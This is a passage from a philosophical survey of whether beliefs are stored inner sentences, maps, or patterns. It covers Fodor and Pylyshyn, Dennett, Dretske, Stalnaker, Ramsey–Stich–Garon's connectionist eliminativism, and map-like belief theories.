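The weak point is the first premise, because each person thinks only finitely many thoughts. Fodor and Pylyshyn answered that the limit comes from memory, attention and time. People can often do better with a pencil and paper, which suggests that their knowledge already covered the harder cases. The connectionists David Rumelhart and James McClelland objected that hardly anybody can make sense of "The man the boy the girl hit kissed moved", although it follows the rules of English. Fodor and Pylyshyn replied that people easily understand sentences about the dog that chased the cat that ate the rat, which also put one clause inside another, but these sentences are finite too. Fodor and Pylyshyn accepted that no argument in advance could force anyone to treat the capacity as unlimited, and they turned to a second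 argument that works without this assumption.

That argument concerns systematicity:

1. Anyone who can think that John loves the girl can also think that the girl loves John.
2. This is not a coincidence, so it needs an explanation.
3. If people build both thoughts from the same representations of John, the girl and loving, then anyone who can form one thought has the parts needed for the other.
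4. If each thought had its own representation without meaningful parts, there would be no reason for the two abilities to go together.
5. So the representations have meaningful parts, as sentences do.

Someone who learns English from a phrase book might know how to ask for the station and nothing else. No native speaker is limited in this way, and Fodor and Pylyshyn thought that no thinker is either. They extended the claim to animals. An animal that can learn to choose a picture in which the square is larger than the triangle should also be able to learn to choose one in which the triangle is larger. They offered no experiment to support this, but said they were "prepared to bet" on it.

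A network might represent the thought that John loves the girl by a set of features, such as John-as-lover, loving and the-girl-as-loved. Fodor and Pylyshyn object that if these features are basic, John-as-lover is no more closely related to John-as-loved than to the feature of having a handle, so a network could have John-as-lover without John-as-loved.

But meaningful parts do not guarantee systematicity either. "John" and "the girl" must also be able to fill both positions in the sentence, which Fodor and Pylyshyn ensured by treating both as noun phrases. A code with grammar and meaningful parts could still allow some names only in first position, so that it could express that John loves the girl but not that the girl loves John. To explain systematicity, the theory must therefore assume both that Mentalese has a grammar and that this grammar lets noun phrases fill either position.

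Fodor and Pylyshyn did not object to networks that implement an inner language, as a computer's circuits implement a program. But they thought such a network would explain how the brain carries out symbolic thinking, not be an alternative to it. Connectionists therefore had to explain systematicity without building a symbolic system out of units. *On being systematically connectionist* (1994) lists several models proposed in answer and notes that it was generally unclear whether they succeeded. Map theorists have replied that maps are systematic too.

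Both arguments are about the representations a thinker can form. Even if they succeed, they do not show that a person who believes something already has a stored sentence for it. An English speaker can produce a sentence they have never written down or memorized, and a thinker might likewise form Mentalese sentences only when needed.

### The queen and the overcoats

The philosopher Daniel Dennett raised the best-known objection to the idea that beliefs are stored sentences in a 1977 review of Fodor's book. A designer of chess programs had told him that a rival program "thinks it should get its queen out early". The description was useful because an opponent could count on chasing the queen around the board. But nothing in the program meant anything like "I should get my queen out early". The tendency emerged from processes that represented other things.

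Suppose a chess program stores the position of every piece and chooses whichever move will let its pieces reach the most squares. A queen on an open board can reach up to 27 squares and a knight no more than 8, so the program will tend to bring its queen out early. It represents pieces, squares and scores, but nothing in it represents when the queen should move.

Another problem is that people have infinitely many beliefs they have never considered, such as that zebras do not wear overcoats or that 10,013 comes after 10,012. A brain cannot store a sentence for each.

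A natural solution is that people store some beliefs and hold the rest tacitly, because they could derive them from the stored ones. Dennett called the mechanism that would derive them an extrapolator-deducer. Kaye (1990), in *Three Studies in Naturalized Philosophical Psychology*, an MIT doctoral dissertation, objects that people also derive things they did not already believe. A man comes home, sees his wife's coat and concludes that she is in. This belief is new, but he may have reached it as quickly, and with as little conscious thought, as the answer about zebras. So neither speed nor consciousness distinguishes what he already believed from what he was only ready to start believing.

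Another of Kaye's cases comes from the philosopher Robert Audi. A man telling a story at dinner is too excited to notice that he is talking too loudly. He would realise it at once if the thought occurred to him, but it has not, and it seems wrong to say he already believes it.

### Fodor's reply

In *Psychosemantics* (1987), Fodor restricted his account to what he considered the core cases, in which a belief acts as a cause in a mental process. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes his slogan, "No Intentional Causation without Explicit Representation". On this account, the belief about zebras needs no explicit representation as long as it plays no part in anyone's thinking. But if a child asks what zebras wear in winter and an adult uses the belief to work out an answer, the adult must have an explicit representation of it by then.

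Fodor replied to the chess example by distinguishing a system's representations from the rules it uses to handle them. A chess program has to represent the board, because it works on that information, but it does not have to represent a rule it never consults, even if its moves conform to that rule.

Some rules must be built in, as Lewis Carroll showed in "What the Tortoise Said to Achilles". The Tortoise accepts that *p*, and that if *p* then *q*, but will not conclude that *q* until Achilles writes down another premise, that the first two together lead to *q*. Then he asks for a further premise, that all three lead to *q*, and so on without end. At some point a reasoner has to draw the conclusion without consulting another statement. Fodor and Pylyshyn used this argument against connectionists who assumed that a symbolic theory must treat every rule as explicit. They held that a symbolic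 machine must explicitly represent the sentences it transforms, but that its entire program can be hard-wired.

This is a good answer to the queen example, but it implies that an accurate and useful belief ascription need not correspond to any inner representation. It also makes it hard to tell which everyday explanations fall within the core. Kaye mentions people who turn a doorknob because they believe that this will open the door. The explanation seems to cite the belief as a cause, so according to Fodor's slogan these people must use a representation meaning that turning the knob opens the door. Perhaps they do so unconsciously. But the connection could also be built into a routine for getting through doors, just as the tendency to move the queen early is built into the chess program. To decide which is true, Fodor needs evidence about the mechanism, and Kaye thought in 1990 that psychologists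 had very little of it.

Whether a rule is explicitly represented also depends on which machine we are describing. Alan Turing showed that one machine can imitate any other of a certain kind by following a description of it. If such a machine imitates a chess machine with hard-wired rules, the rules are explicit in the imitator, which reads a description of them, but not in the chess machine, which runs without reading any. Fodor's test gives a clear answer for each machine, but to apply it to a brain, we would first have to know which processes read something and which simply run.

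### What "explicit" means

Writers on the subject used "explicit" in different ways. In "Styles of Mental Representation", from the early 1980s, Dennett called information explicit if the system contains a physical structure that expresses it and a mechanism for reading that structure. The structure must be built from elements that have an interpretation. He called information implicit if it follows logically from what is explicit, and tacit if it is built into the way the system works, as arithmetic is in a pocket calculator.

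Cummins's *Inexplicit information* (1986) described several ways a program can contain information without explicitly representing it. One depends on the stage the program has reached. If the program starts a routine only when some condition holds, then its running that routine carries the information that the condition holds, even if it keeps no record of the condition.

Kirsh (1990), in *When is Information Explicitly Represented?*, proposed that information is explicit when a system can access it in constant time, meaning that access takes no longer when more information is stored.

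By all three standards, the chess program does not explicitly represent that its queen should come out early. The standards differ on a simpler piece of information, that the queen has not moved yet. Suppose the program keeps a complete list of the moves so far. No single entry records that the queen has not moved, but this follows from the list, so it is implicit in Dennett's terms. The program can determine this by reading the whole list, which takes longer as the game goes on, so the information is not explicit by Kirsh's standard either.

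Now suppose we add an index that takes the program straight to any moves the queen has made. The program can tell in one step that there are none, so the information becomes explicit by Kirsh's standard. It still looks implicit by Dennett's, unless an empty index entry counts as a structure that expresses it. Finally, suppose the program keeps no list but has an opening routine that it leaves as soon as its queen moves. While running this routine, it has the information in one of Cummins's inexplicit ways and can play accordingly without a record to look up.

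In its basic sense, "explicit" requires both a distinct vehicle and readiness for use. The index shows that a system can have information ready for use without clearly having a distinct vehicle for it. A hiking map has no separate mark meaning that the river lies south of the peak, but a walker can see this at a glance. If readiness for use is enough, a map can satisfy Fodor's slogan as well as a sentence can, so the slogan doesn't favor sentences over maps.

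Psychologists generally call knowledge explicit when a person can put it into words, as Kirsh (2009) explains in *Knowledge, explicit vs implicit*. By this standard, a Mentalese sentence that its owner could never report would be implicit knowledge, though it would be explicit by Dennett's definition.

### Believing as readiness to use a representation

Fodor's slogan requires a person to have a representation when a belief causes something. It does not require them to have stored the representation beforehand. Kaye therefore had room to propose an account of belief that keeps explicit representations but does without the requirement of storage. He held that to believe that *p* is to be disposed to use a representation meaning that *p* in two ways whenever one explicitly forms it:

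- as a basis for inference and explanation;
- as a basis for planning, deciding and acting.

To count as a belief, a state must both play a role in reasoning and guide action. Someone exploring a hypothesis may draw conclusions from it but would not bet on it, so a role in reasoning is not enough. Desires and intentions also guide action, so a role in action is not enough either.

Kaye supported the proposal with the case of a man who stored a sentence meaning that Jesus turned water into wine and later lost his faith. He has not come across the sentence since, and he will erase it when he does. Until then it is still in his head, but he would not act on it or assert it, so it is implausible that he still believes it. A defender of the belief box can reply that the sentence is no longer in the box, because being in the box is a matter of functional role. But then whether the man believes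 it depends on the sentence's role rather than on whether it is stored.

In another case, Romulus has a stored representation for each of his beliefs. Remus has stored none of these, but he can derive them from others that he has stored. Where Romulus has stored *p*, for instance, Remus has stored *q* and "if *q* then *p*", and he derives *p* exactly when Romulus would retrieve it. The two men behave and reason alike. If beliefs had to be stored, Remus would have none of Romulus's beliefs, which Kaye found wildly implausible. The case is less of a problem for Fodor's slogan, since each man has an explicit representation of *p* when it affects what he does.

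Kaye's proposal differs from the older dispositionalism because the dispositions are to use representations in inner processes, not simply to behave in certain ways. Field had suggested something similar in 1978, though he developed it as a theory of stored sentences plus a disposition to infer. Kaye's definition does not specify the format of the representation. He considered this an advantage, because people ascribe beliefs to animals and young children, and he doubted that they have an inner language like ours.

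The man at dinner is still a problem for the definition, because he seems to meet it before the thought that he is talking too loudly has occurred to him. If he formed that thought, he would accept it at once and lower his voice. Kaye recognised that his account had to separate what people believe from what they are merely disposed to start believing. The definition could also require that a believer be able to use the representation without first working out whether it is true. But Remus has to derive *p* before he can use it, so this condition would have to allow some kinds of working out and exclude others.

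## Which parts of a belief-desire explanation name inner causes (1984–1991)

Fodor and Kaye disagreed about whether a belief has to be stored, but both thought it guides action through an explicit representation. Other philosophers of the period started from the everyday explanations in which people mention beliefs. Suppose Alice went to her office this morning because she believed her research assistant was there and she wanted to talk to him. From this we learn, for instance, that she might well have stayed at home if she had heard he was ill. But it is not obvious what has to be going on inside her for the explanation to be true.

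The word "because" is difficult to explain. Alice may also have wanted to send some e-mail and believed that she could do it from the office. That would have been a good reason to go, but perhaps it is not why she went. The American philosopher Donald Davidson argued in 1963 that the reason for which a person acts is the one that causes the action. As *Dretske on how reasons explain behavior* (2010) points out, anyone who accepts this needs to explain how states with content can be causes.

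### Beliefs and desires defined together

The American philosopher Robert Stalnaker (1984), in *Inquiry*, defended what he called a pragmatic approach to the mind against a linguistic one, which explains thought by analogy with speech. His definitions of belief and desire, which Stanley, in *“Assertion” and Intentionality*, quotes in full, come as a pair:

- To desire that *p* is to be disposed to do things that would tend to make *p* true if one's beliefs were true.
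- To believe that *p* is to be disposed to do things that would tend to satisfy one's desires if *p* and one's other beliefs were true.

Alice's trip fits this pattern because, if her assistant is at the office, going there will tend to get her the conversation she wants. But the trip would fit equally well if she wanted to avoid him and believed he was working from home. Observing more of what she does would rule out some combinations, but we could often still attribute a strange belief to her by pairing it with a strange desire.

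Stalnaker therefore added a condition about how beliefs arise. Under optimal conditions, a person is in the state of believing that *p* only if *p* is true, and is in it because *p*, or something that entails *p*, is true. He called this relation indication, and the rings of a tree indicate its age in the same way. If Alice, with her eyes and memory working well, gets into a state only when her assistant is at the office, then that state is about his being there and not at home. She can still be wrong, because conditions are not always optimal.

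Neither condition specifies the form of the inner state. Stalnaker (1990), in *Mental Content and Linguistic Form*, gives the example of Angus, who says that Edinburgh is closer to Liverpool than to London and acts accordingly. When he wanted to go from Edinburgh to one of the two cities, whichever was nearer, he went to Liverpool. He may consult a mental map, or he may store the information in an inner code whose grammar is quite unlike that of English. Stalnaker thinks that Angus surely has the belief in either case. He allows that there may be good evidence that people store some information in inner sentences, but he does not think we make any such claim when we say what somebody believes.

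This freedom about form makes it hard to distinguish beliefs in necessary truths. Stalnaker identifies the content of a belief with the possibilities it leaves open. The belief that the assistant is at the office divides possibilities into those in which he is there and those in which he is not, and its content has no finer structure than that. But "seventeen is a prime number" and "the angles of a Euclidean triangle add up to a straight angle" are both true in every possibility, so they have the same content. Pettit (1998), in *Practical Belief and Philosophical Theory*, observes that on this view everyone strictly speaking believes all necessary truths, along with everything that follows from their other beliefs, so Alice already believes every theorem of arithmetic. Stalnaker regarded such cases as a puzzle to explain away, because he thought he had an independent argument that contents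 are this coarse. Stanley does not find his explanations convincing.

The definition also leaves the word "because" unexplained. Pettit describes an improved version that applies to all of a person's beliefs at once. On this version, a person believes whatever is true in all the possible worlds where their whole pattern of behaviour would best satisfy their desires. (David Lewis also took the whole system of belief as the unit of content.) In each of Alice's worlds, her assistant is at the office and she can send e-mail from there. She therefore has both beliefs, but the definition doesn't settle which of them led her to go to the office this morning.

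### Dretske on why the map steers

Another American philosopher, Fred Dretske, took up the causal question in *Explaining Behavior* (1988). When a soprano's high note shatters a glass, the meaning of her words makes no difference to the glass. Dretske asked whether the contents of beliefs make any more difference to how our bodies move. *It Is What You Think* describes the worry that if a state of Alice's brain moves her legs by its electrical and chemical properties, it would apparently have moved them in the same way without having any content.

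Dretske's answer depends on a distinction between two kinds of cause. Dretske (2004), in *Psychological vs. Biological Explanations of Behavior*, defines a triggering cause as an event or condition that is regularly followed by a certain kind of effect. A structuring cause is an event that makes a triggering cause produce its effect. Lockery and Stich (1989), in *Prospects for Animal Models of Mental Representation*, illustrate this with a friend's house where the garage door opens on a hot day. The heat bent a metal strip in the thermostat, which closed a circuit and started the motor. A visitor who understood every step could still ask why the thermostat is connected to the garage door and not to the furnace. Perhaps the owner found that opening the door cools the house, or wired it that way as a joke. The heat is the triggering cause, and whatever led him to wire it that way is the structuring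 cause.

Dretske argued that learning can do the owner's job. His model was a rat that gets food for pressing a lever, but only while a light is on:

1. Before training, some state C in the rat's brain regularly occurs when the light is on. C indicates the light, but does not make the rat press anything.
2. Sooner or later the rat happens to press the lever while the light is on, and gets food.
3. As this is repeated, C comes to cause the pressing movement, M. It does so because it indicates the light, since only presses made with the light on bring food.
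4. C now has the function of indicating the light. Dretske says that it therefore represents the light, and it can misrepresent if something else sets it off.

For Dretske, behaviour is the whole process of an inner state C causing a movement M, not just M. This process exists because of what C indicated, while C's neural properties explain why M occurs at a given moment. According to *Metaphysical worries*, physical and psychological explanations do not compete on this view because they explain different things.

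Dretske called C a belief, or at least a primitive one, and borrowed Frank Ramsey's phrase about steering by a map. On his account, inner structures get "their maplike quality" by steering the system with the information they carry. They need not be laid out like a map. C could be the firing of a single neuron, with no internal relations that correspond to anything in the rat's cage.

The obvious complaint is that Dretske explained the wiring and left the single act unexplained. According to *Can mental representations be triggering causes?* (2003), many critics objected that he had shown why one type of state causes one type of movement, when they wanted to know how content contributes each time. If we ask why the rat pressed the lever at five past ten, the answer is that the light came on and set off C, whose neural properties did the rest. A defender can reply that the wiring helps to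 produce every press, so its history is part of the explanation of this one. That seems right, but the same history is equally part of the explanation of every other press. (The 2003 paper itself argues that Dretske's own account of behaviour can be extended to give content a role in each act.)

Ludwig (1993), in *Dretske on Explaining Behavior*, raises further problems, including one about timing. C acquires the function of indicating the light only when it already causes M, so this function cannot have made C cause M. The earlier fact that C indicated the light did that. Mentioning the function may point us to this earlier fact, but Ludwig wonders why we wouldn't then just mention the fact itself. He also imagines a person who came into existence five minutes ago. We would say that she opened the window because she wanted fresh air, though she has almost no history of learning. This objection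 relies on an intuition about a bizarre case, which Dretske could reject.

Ludwig also uses Chisholm's old objection to behavioural definitions of belief against Dretske, and this is harder to dismiss. Alice's belief that her assistant is at the office would keep her away if she wanted to avoid him, so a link between one inner state and one movement is a poor model of her belief. Dretske could reply that learning recruits the state for a flexible role, but then simple reward would no longer explain how this happens. Lockery and Stich also thought Dretske's account a poor model of human belief, though they found that it fits well with the neurobiology of conditioning and could be useful in animal psychology.

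### Two small networks

Ramsey, Stich and Garon (1990), in *Connectionism, Eliminativism and the Future of Folk Psychology*, tried to say exactly what common sense assumes about the insides of people like Alice, whose two reasons for going to the office are their example. (This is William Ramsey, not Frank.) They named the assumption propositional modularity. It has three parts, which concern beliefs, desires and other states with contents:

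- They are functionally discrete, so a person can gain or lose one at a time. Henry may wake from a nap having forgotten that the car keys are in the refrigerator, and having forgotten nothing else.
- They are semantically interpretable. We generalise about them by their contents, as when we say that people who see a dog nearby typically come to believe that there is a dog nearby.
- They cause other such states and, in the end, behaviour. One belief can be active on an occasion while another that would have had the same result stays idle.

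According to Ramsey and colleagues, common sense treats it as a factual question whether Alice went to the office because she wanted to talk to her assistant, because she wanted to send e-mail, or for both reasons. The same goes for reasoning. Inspector Clouseau knows that the village hotel is closed for the season and that the morning train is out of service. The butler claims to have stayed at the hotel and come back on the train. When Clouseau concludes that the butler is lying, he may have relied on what he knows about the hotel, what he knows about the train, or both.

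Most psychological models of memory at the time fitted these assumptions. The authors built a connectionist network, Network A, to show that some such networks do not. It had 16 input units, four hidden units between input and output, and one output unit. They trained it to judge 16 propositions, ten true and six false, such as "Dogs have fur" and "Fish have legs". Each proposition was coded as 16 ones and zeros, eight for the animal and eight for the feature, so "Dogs have fur" was 11000011 00001111. A learning procedure called back propagation adjusted the strengths of the connections and the bias on each hidden and output unit until the output was above 0.9 for every true proposition and below 0.1 for every false one.

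If every unit is connected to every unit in the next layer, the network stores everything it has learned in 68 connection strengths and five biases. None of these numbers is specific to one proposition. "Dogs have fur" switches on eight inputs, which send signals along 32 connections to the hidden units. "Dogs have legs" switches on six of the same inputs, and so uses 24 of the same connections. Altering one of these connections to change the first answer could also change the second. Ramsey and colleagues concluded that it makes no sense to ask whether the network's representation of one particular proposition caused a given answer.

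They then trained Network B in the same way on the same sixteen propositions plus one more, "Fish have eggs". The addition would be easy to find in a memory model that stores each proposition separately. Here, the numbers differed in many places across the network, and no part of the difference corresponded to the new proposition. But the new proposition may not explain all of these differences, because networks usually start training from random settings, and two networks trained on the same sixteen propositions from different starting points would also differ throughout. This variation supports another of their points. We ordinarily treat everyone who believes that dogs have fur as alike in a way that matters for psychology, but networks that store this information equally well may have nothing in common that anyone could describe in terms of units and connections.

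From this they concluded that if networks of this kind turn out to be the best account of human memory, then there are no beliefs. *Folk Psychology and Cognitive Architecture* describes this as the most widely debated argument from connectionism to eliminativism, the view that beliefs and similar states do not exist. Ramsey and colleagues thought it too early to tell whether the networks were right. They expected critics such as Fodor and Pylyshyn to welcome the conditional and argue that, since people obviously have beliefs, the networks must be wrong.

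The step from "no discrete states" to "no beliefs" needs more support, because showing that a theory is mistaken does not always show that the things it describes are unreal. Astronomers still believed in the planets after Copernicus corrected Ptolemy, whereas chemists concluded that phlogiston, the substance that burning things were supposed to release, did not exist. Ramsey and colleagues say that we have to look for something in the new theory close enough to the old idea to identify with it, and they admit that this is a judgement call. The philosopher William Lycan was willing to accept that belief might turn out to be an inner state with only a few of the properties we ascribe to it. Ramsey and colleagues replied that, by such a loose standard, we might as well say that phlogiston exists and is oxygen.

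### Replies to the argument

Some critics denied that we could learn anything about human memory from such small networks. Dennett, among others, doubted that a method that works for fifteen or twenty propositions would work for hundreds of thousands. Henry can also learn where his keys are without having his whole memory retrained. One reply was that Network A had at least generalised, since it correctly accepted "Cats have legs" and rejected "Cats have scales", though neither was in its training set. In any case, the claim is about what follows if the networks succeed, so their failure would not refute it.

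A more direct reply is that the networks might store propositions separately in a way nobody has noticed. A word processor can scatter the parts of a sentence across a computer's memory, where someone inspecting the memory might never find the sentence, yet the program can delete it without changing the others. Ramsey and colleagues conceded that a hidden code of this sort would seriously undermine their argument, but saw no reason to expect one.

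Others proposed identifying a belief with the pattern of activity that a proposition produces in the four hidden units, since each proposition produces a different pattern. But these patterns last only as long as the input, whereas most people who believe that kangaroos are marsupials have believed it for years without thinking about it. The philosophers Ned Block and Frank Jackson suggested identifying the belief with something more durable, the network's disposition to produce the pattern. Ramsey, Stich and Garon accepted that such dispositions last, but not that they are separate causes. The same connections underlie all of the dispositions, so they saw no way for Clouseau's disposition about the train to play a part in his reasoning while the one about the hotel did not.

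The British philosopher Andy Clark looked for a resemblance between networks at a higher level than their individual connections. Two networks with quite different connection strengths may still group their inputs in the same way, for instance by treating dogs and cats as similar and fish as different. A psychologist could then describe what the networks share. This is a good reply to the claim that they have nothing in common, but it is weaker as a reply to the point about causes, because a tendency to group cats with dogs is not a separate state for each proposition.

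Stalnaker's example of Angus suggests that common sense is not committed to discrete inner states, at least when the question is only whether someone has a belief. Stich himself came to think that the target of eliminativism needed clarifying. In *What is folk psychology?*, Stich and Ravenscroft (1994) argued that "folk psychology" is ambiguous in a way that matters to eliminativism. It can refer to whatever knowledge people use to understand each other, or to the theory implicit in how they talk about minds, and the two may have different commitments.

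### Causes that a belief guarantees

Frank Jackson and Philip Pettit offered a way for a belief to explain an action without being a separate part of the mechanism that produces it. In "Program Explanation" (1990), they argued that a property can be relevant to an effect even if it does not itself produce that effect. One of their examples is a sealed flask that cracks when the water in it boils. Certain molecules hit the glass hard enough to break it. The temperature does not itself break the glass, but it makes it almost certain that some molecules will hit with enough force, so if those particular molecules had not broken it, others would have.

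Jackson and Pettit said that the temperature "programs for" a cause of the crack. The analogy is with a computer program, which ensures that a result appears on the screen, although electrical events in the circuits produce it. Mentioning the temperature also conveys that the flask would have cracked even if the collisions had been a little different, which a list of collisions would leave out.

In the same way, Alice's belief that her assistant is at the office, together with her wish to talk to him, could ensure that some brain state takes her there. That state might be different next week, and different again in somebody else. It doesn't have to be a separate state, either. The fact that Network A has learned that dogs have fur ensures that its connections will produce an output above 0.9 when it receives that proposition, even though no connection is reserved for it. Nothing in the network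 corresponds to each belief, but on this view Ramsey and colleagues were mistaken to infer from this that there are no beliefs.

This works well when one belief explains an action, but less well for Alice, who has two reasons. If either belief-desire pair would have been enough to get her to the office, each seems to ensure that some brain state takes her there, just as it would if she had gone for both reasons. To say that only the wish to talk moved her, Jackson and Pettit would need a further fact about which pair ensured that the brain state that actually operated was present. It is hard to see what that fact could be in a brain organised like Network A.

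Their view also has some implications for what goes on inside the agent. Ned Block had imagined a machine that holds a sensible conversation by looking up every reply in a gigantic list prepared in advance. It behaves intelligently, but most people hesitate to say that it thinks. Pettit, citing Block and Jackson, accepts that a definition of belief by behaviour almost certainly has to require that the agent's dispositions be organised in a certain way.

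### Dennett's real patterns

Dennett's alternative begins with a method of prediction he called the intentional stance. We treat something as a rational agent, work out what it ought to believe given its situation and what it ought to want given its needs, and predict that it will act rationally on those beliefs and desires. He contrasted this with the design stance, where we predict that an alarm clock will ring by assuming it works as designed, and the physical stance, where we predict using the laws of physics. Dennett is an interpretationist, and for him a believer is anything whose behavior we can reliably predict from the intentional stance.

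In one of Dennett's examples, a woman answers the telephone and hears that her husband is on his way home with his boss for dinner. She asks him to pick up a bottle of wine. Anyone listening can predict that within the hour a car will pull up with two people in it, one of them carrying a bottle. A Martian who knew the position of every particle in the area could make the same prediction, but only after an enormous calculation. If it did not think of people as having beliefs and desires, it would be amazed at how easily we make the prediction. Dennett thinks this Martian would be missing something real.

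In "Real Patterns" (1991), Dennett holds that a pattern is real if there is a description of the data that is shorter than listing everything, whether or not anyone has noticed it. For example, a grid of 900 dots might show alternating black and white bars, with some of the dots the wrong colour. Listing every dot takes 900 binary digits. If only 1 per cent of the dots are wrong, it is much shorter to describe the bars and list the nine exceptions. Ten digits are enough to pick out any one dot, so the list takes about 90. At 25 per cent error, even an ideal code for the exceptions saves less than a fifth of the 900 digits. If each dot is as likely to be wrong as right, describing the bars saves nothing, and there is no longer a pattern.

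On this account, beliefs are patterns in what people do. Describing Alice's behaviour in terms of her beliefs and desires is vastly shorter than describing her particles, and it usually leads to correct predictions. Two observers might even attribute different beliefs to her and each make different wrong predictions. Dennett accepts that there may then be no further fact about which observer is right. He can say the same about Alice's two reasons. If nothing she did or would do distinguishes them, perhaps nothing makes it true that she acted for one reason and not the other.

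Fodor would naturally object that the success of these predictions needs an explanation, and that inner states with the right contents would provide one. Dennett agrees that something in the brain must produce the pattern, but he sees no reason why it should have a part for each belief. The chess program, for example, really did tend to bring its queen out early, though it had no separate part for that belief.

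### What each position requires inside the head

The table shows what must be inside Alice for her to believe that her assistant is at the office and to go there because she believes it. It also shows whether a brain that stored information the way Network A does could provide this.

| Position | What must be inside Alice | Would a brain like Network A do? |
|---|---|---|
| Stalnaker | States of any form that vary with her surroundings and dispose her to act accordingly | Yes |
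| Dretske | A state that came to control her movements because of what it indicated | Only if learning gave control to an identifiable state |
| Ramsey and colleagues, on what common sense assumes | A discrete state with this content, which can act while her other beliefs stay idle | No |
| Jackson and Pettit | Some suitably organised cause, whose presence her belief ensures | Yes, though it may be unclear which of two beliefs was responsible |
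| Dennett | Whatever produces the pattern in her behaviour | Yes |

None of these positions requires Alice to have inner sentences, but the third is the hardest to meet without them. Angus's mental map meets only part of it. Seeing on the map that Liverpool is closer can cause his choice, while other facts he could have read off play no part. But like the hiking map, Angus's has no separate mark for each fact, so he could not forget that Liverpool is closer, as Henry forgot about his keys, without changing the rest of the map. If common sense does assume that people can lose any one belief on its own, then beliefs stored in a map fit that assumption almost as badly as beliefs stored in Network A.

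## The theory that belief is map-like (1990–2006)

Angus's mental map represents the distances between cities, which maps do well. In the 1990s several philosophers, most of them with ties to Australia, asked whether maps could be a model for all of a person's beliefs. They needed an answer to Fodor and Pylyshyn, who had argued that only an inner language explains why anyone who can think that John loves the girl can also think that the girl loves John.

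David Braddon-Mitchell and John Fitzpatrick argued in "Explanation and the Language of Thought" (1990; reprinted in Fetzer 1991, *Epistemology and Cognition*) that nobody can infer an inner language from the fact that thought is systematic. They left it to psychologists to find out whether people have one, and they did not claim that beliefs are maps.

Fodor and Pylyshyn had objected that a connectionist network would be systematic only by luck, whereas an inner language guarantees systematicity. Braddon-Mitchell and Fitzpatrick replied that natural selection, not luck, would be responsible. They compared the mind to a tree that a gardener has trimmed into the shape of a giraffe. A good theory of trees explains how such trimming is possible, and a theory on which the tree had to be giraffe-shaped would be worse. Selection makes it less surprising that people think systematically, but it doesn't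 explain how their brains do so, because it can only favour a capacity that some mechanism already provides.

They also warned that an inner language is too easy to find. We could list every brain state that ever accompanies the belief that dogs bark and call the whole list a symbol with that meaning. If we did the same for every other belief, we could describe any brain as containing symbols. They said one could use similar tricks to find the theorems of *Principia Mathematica* in the Canberra telephone directory. Fodor needs symbols that are real structures and cause behaviour. To show that such symbols exist, neuroscientists would have to divide up brain states in much the same way for independent reasons, as anatomists and physiologists both recognise the heart.

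### Maps can be rearranged too

Braddon-Mitchell and Frank Jackson argued in their textbook *Philosophy of Mind and Cognition* (1996) that maps offer a mechanism for systematic and productive representation. Blumson discusses their argument in *Mental Maps* using two suburbs of Melbourne. Anyone who can understand a map on which Collingwood lies east of Fitzroy can also understand one on which Fitzroy lies east of Collingwood, so maps are systematic. They are also productive, because people can understand indefinitely many maps they have never seen. Even two symbols are enough for this if the map has a scale, since every change in the gap between them represents a different distance.

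If this is right, systematicity and productivity do not favour sentences over maps. (Blumson himself disagrees, because he thinks that maps and sentences have the same kind of grammar.)

The American philosopher David Lewis used the same suburbs to show how the two formats differ. *Reduction of Mind* (Lewis 1994) describes a sheet of paper from which we can learn, among other things, that Collingwood is east of Fitzroy. If the sheet is full of writing, we may be able to tear out a snippet that says only that. If it is a map, any snippet that shows Collingwood east of Fitzroy will also show other things, such as that the suburbs are adjacent and that a street runs along the border. A hologram of the map is even less like writing, because each piece of a broken hologram still shows how the suburbs are arranged, though the fine detail is blurred. Lewis put connectionist networks in the same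 class as holograms.

Maps also have no smallest part that is true or false. Braddon-Mitchell and Jackson, in a passage that Blumson quotes, point out that one could cut a map into many different jigsaw puzzles, and no puzzle's pieces would be more basic than another's. If we kept tearing Lewis's snippet down to a scrap of grey, there would be no definite moment when it stopped representing anything. Writing is different, because half of the sentence "Collingwood is east of Fitzroy" is neither true nor false.

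Lewis argued against an imaginary opponent, Strawman, who thinks that common sense already includes the idea of an inner language. Lewis held that common sense leaves open whether there is one, and he did not conclude that beliefs are map-like. He thought that if Strawman instead presented the inner language as a new scientific hypothesis, Strawman would no longer be entitled to support it with our ordinary judgements about who believes what.

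Margolis and Laurence (2002), in *Lewis's Strawman*, agree that common sense does not settle what form beliefs take. They see no difficulty here for the real philosophers whom Strawman resembles, because nearly all of them already treated the inner language as an empirical hypothesis. Lewis also expected science to discover which inner states play the role we ordinarily give to beliefs, and those states could turn out to be sentences. This reply seems fair, but it works equally well for maps, so the choice between sentences and maps depends on which explains more.

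### Moving the peak

*Sentence-Like vs. Map-Like Representations* (Schwitzgebel 2006) compares the two with an example. Sam believes that a mountain peak is 10 km north of a river and 10 km south of the coast, and that an oasis lies 5 km due east of the peak. He then learns that the peak is 15 km north of the river and 5 km south of the coast.

Suppose the river and the coast both run straight from west to east. We can give each place two numbers, its distance in km east of the peak's original position and north of the river. The peak starts at (0, 10) and the oasis at (5, 10). If Sam has a map, he moves the peak to (0, 15) and leaves the oasis where it is. The oasis is now 5 km east and 5 km south of the peak, so it is southeast of the peak and √(5² + 5²) ≈ 7.1 km away. The peak is also 5 km nearer the coast, so Sam could have worked out the second half of the news from the first.

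Now suppose that Sam has a list of sentences instead and edits only the one about the peak and the river.

| | Before | Map, after moving the peak | List, after editing one sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peak from river | 10 km north | 15 km north | 15 km north |
| Peak from coast | 10 km south | 5 km south | 10 km south |
| Oasis from peak | 5 km due east | about 7.1 km southeast | 5 km due east |
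| Oasis from river | 10 km north | 10 km north | 10 km north |

The list is now inconsistent, because an oasis 10 km north of the river cannot be due east of a peak 15 km north of the river. To repair the list, Sam must notice the conflict and work out which other sentences to change.

The map's advantage depends on what Sam originally knew. If a traveller had told him only that the oasis was 5 km due east of the peak, he should have moved the oasis along with the peak. The map does not record that he placed the oasis by reference to the peak, so moving the peak alone gives him a new and unjustified belief about the oasis. The list does better here, since its sentence about the oasis and the peak is still correct. The format of a map does not ensure that moving a mark changes the right contents.

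The example is also about geography, which favours maps. Schwitzgebel therefore adds the case of a department where Gary has replaced Georgia as chair. Anyone who hears this seems to know at once that Gary will run the meetings and sign the forms, and that Georgia will be back in her usual office. This case has no obvious spatial layout, but something like an organisation chart could represent it. The chart would already have lines from the chair's box to the meetings and the forms, so putting Gary's name in that box would connect him to both.

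Yet people also go to the chair's office looking for Georgia after Gary has moved in. On the sentence view, they have failed to draw a conclusion, but on the map view it is hard to see how they could have learned about Gary without their other beliefs changing too. People also make many inferences quickly and without noticing, so the apparent effortlessness of the other conclusions does not show that nobody drew them. Sam's map saves him the work of updating, but he must still have some process that reads the new direction from it.

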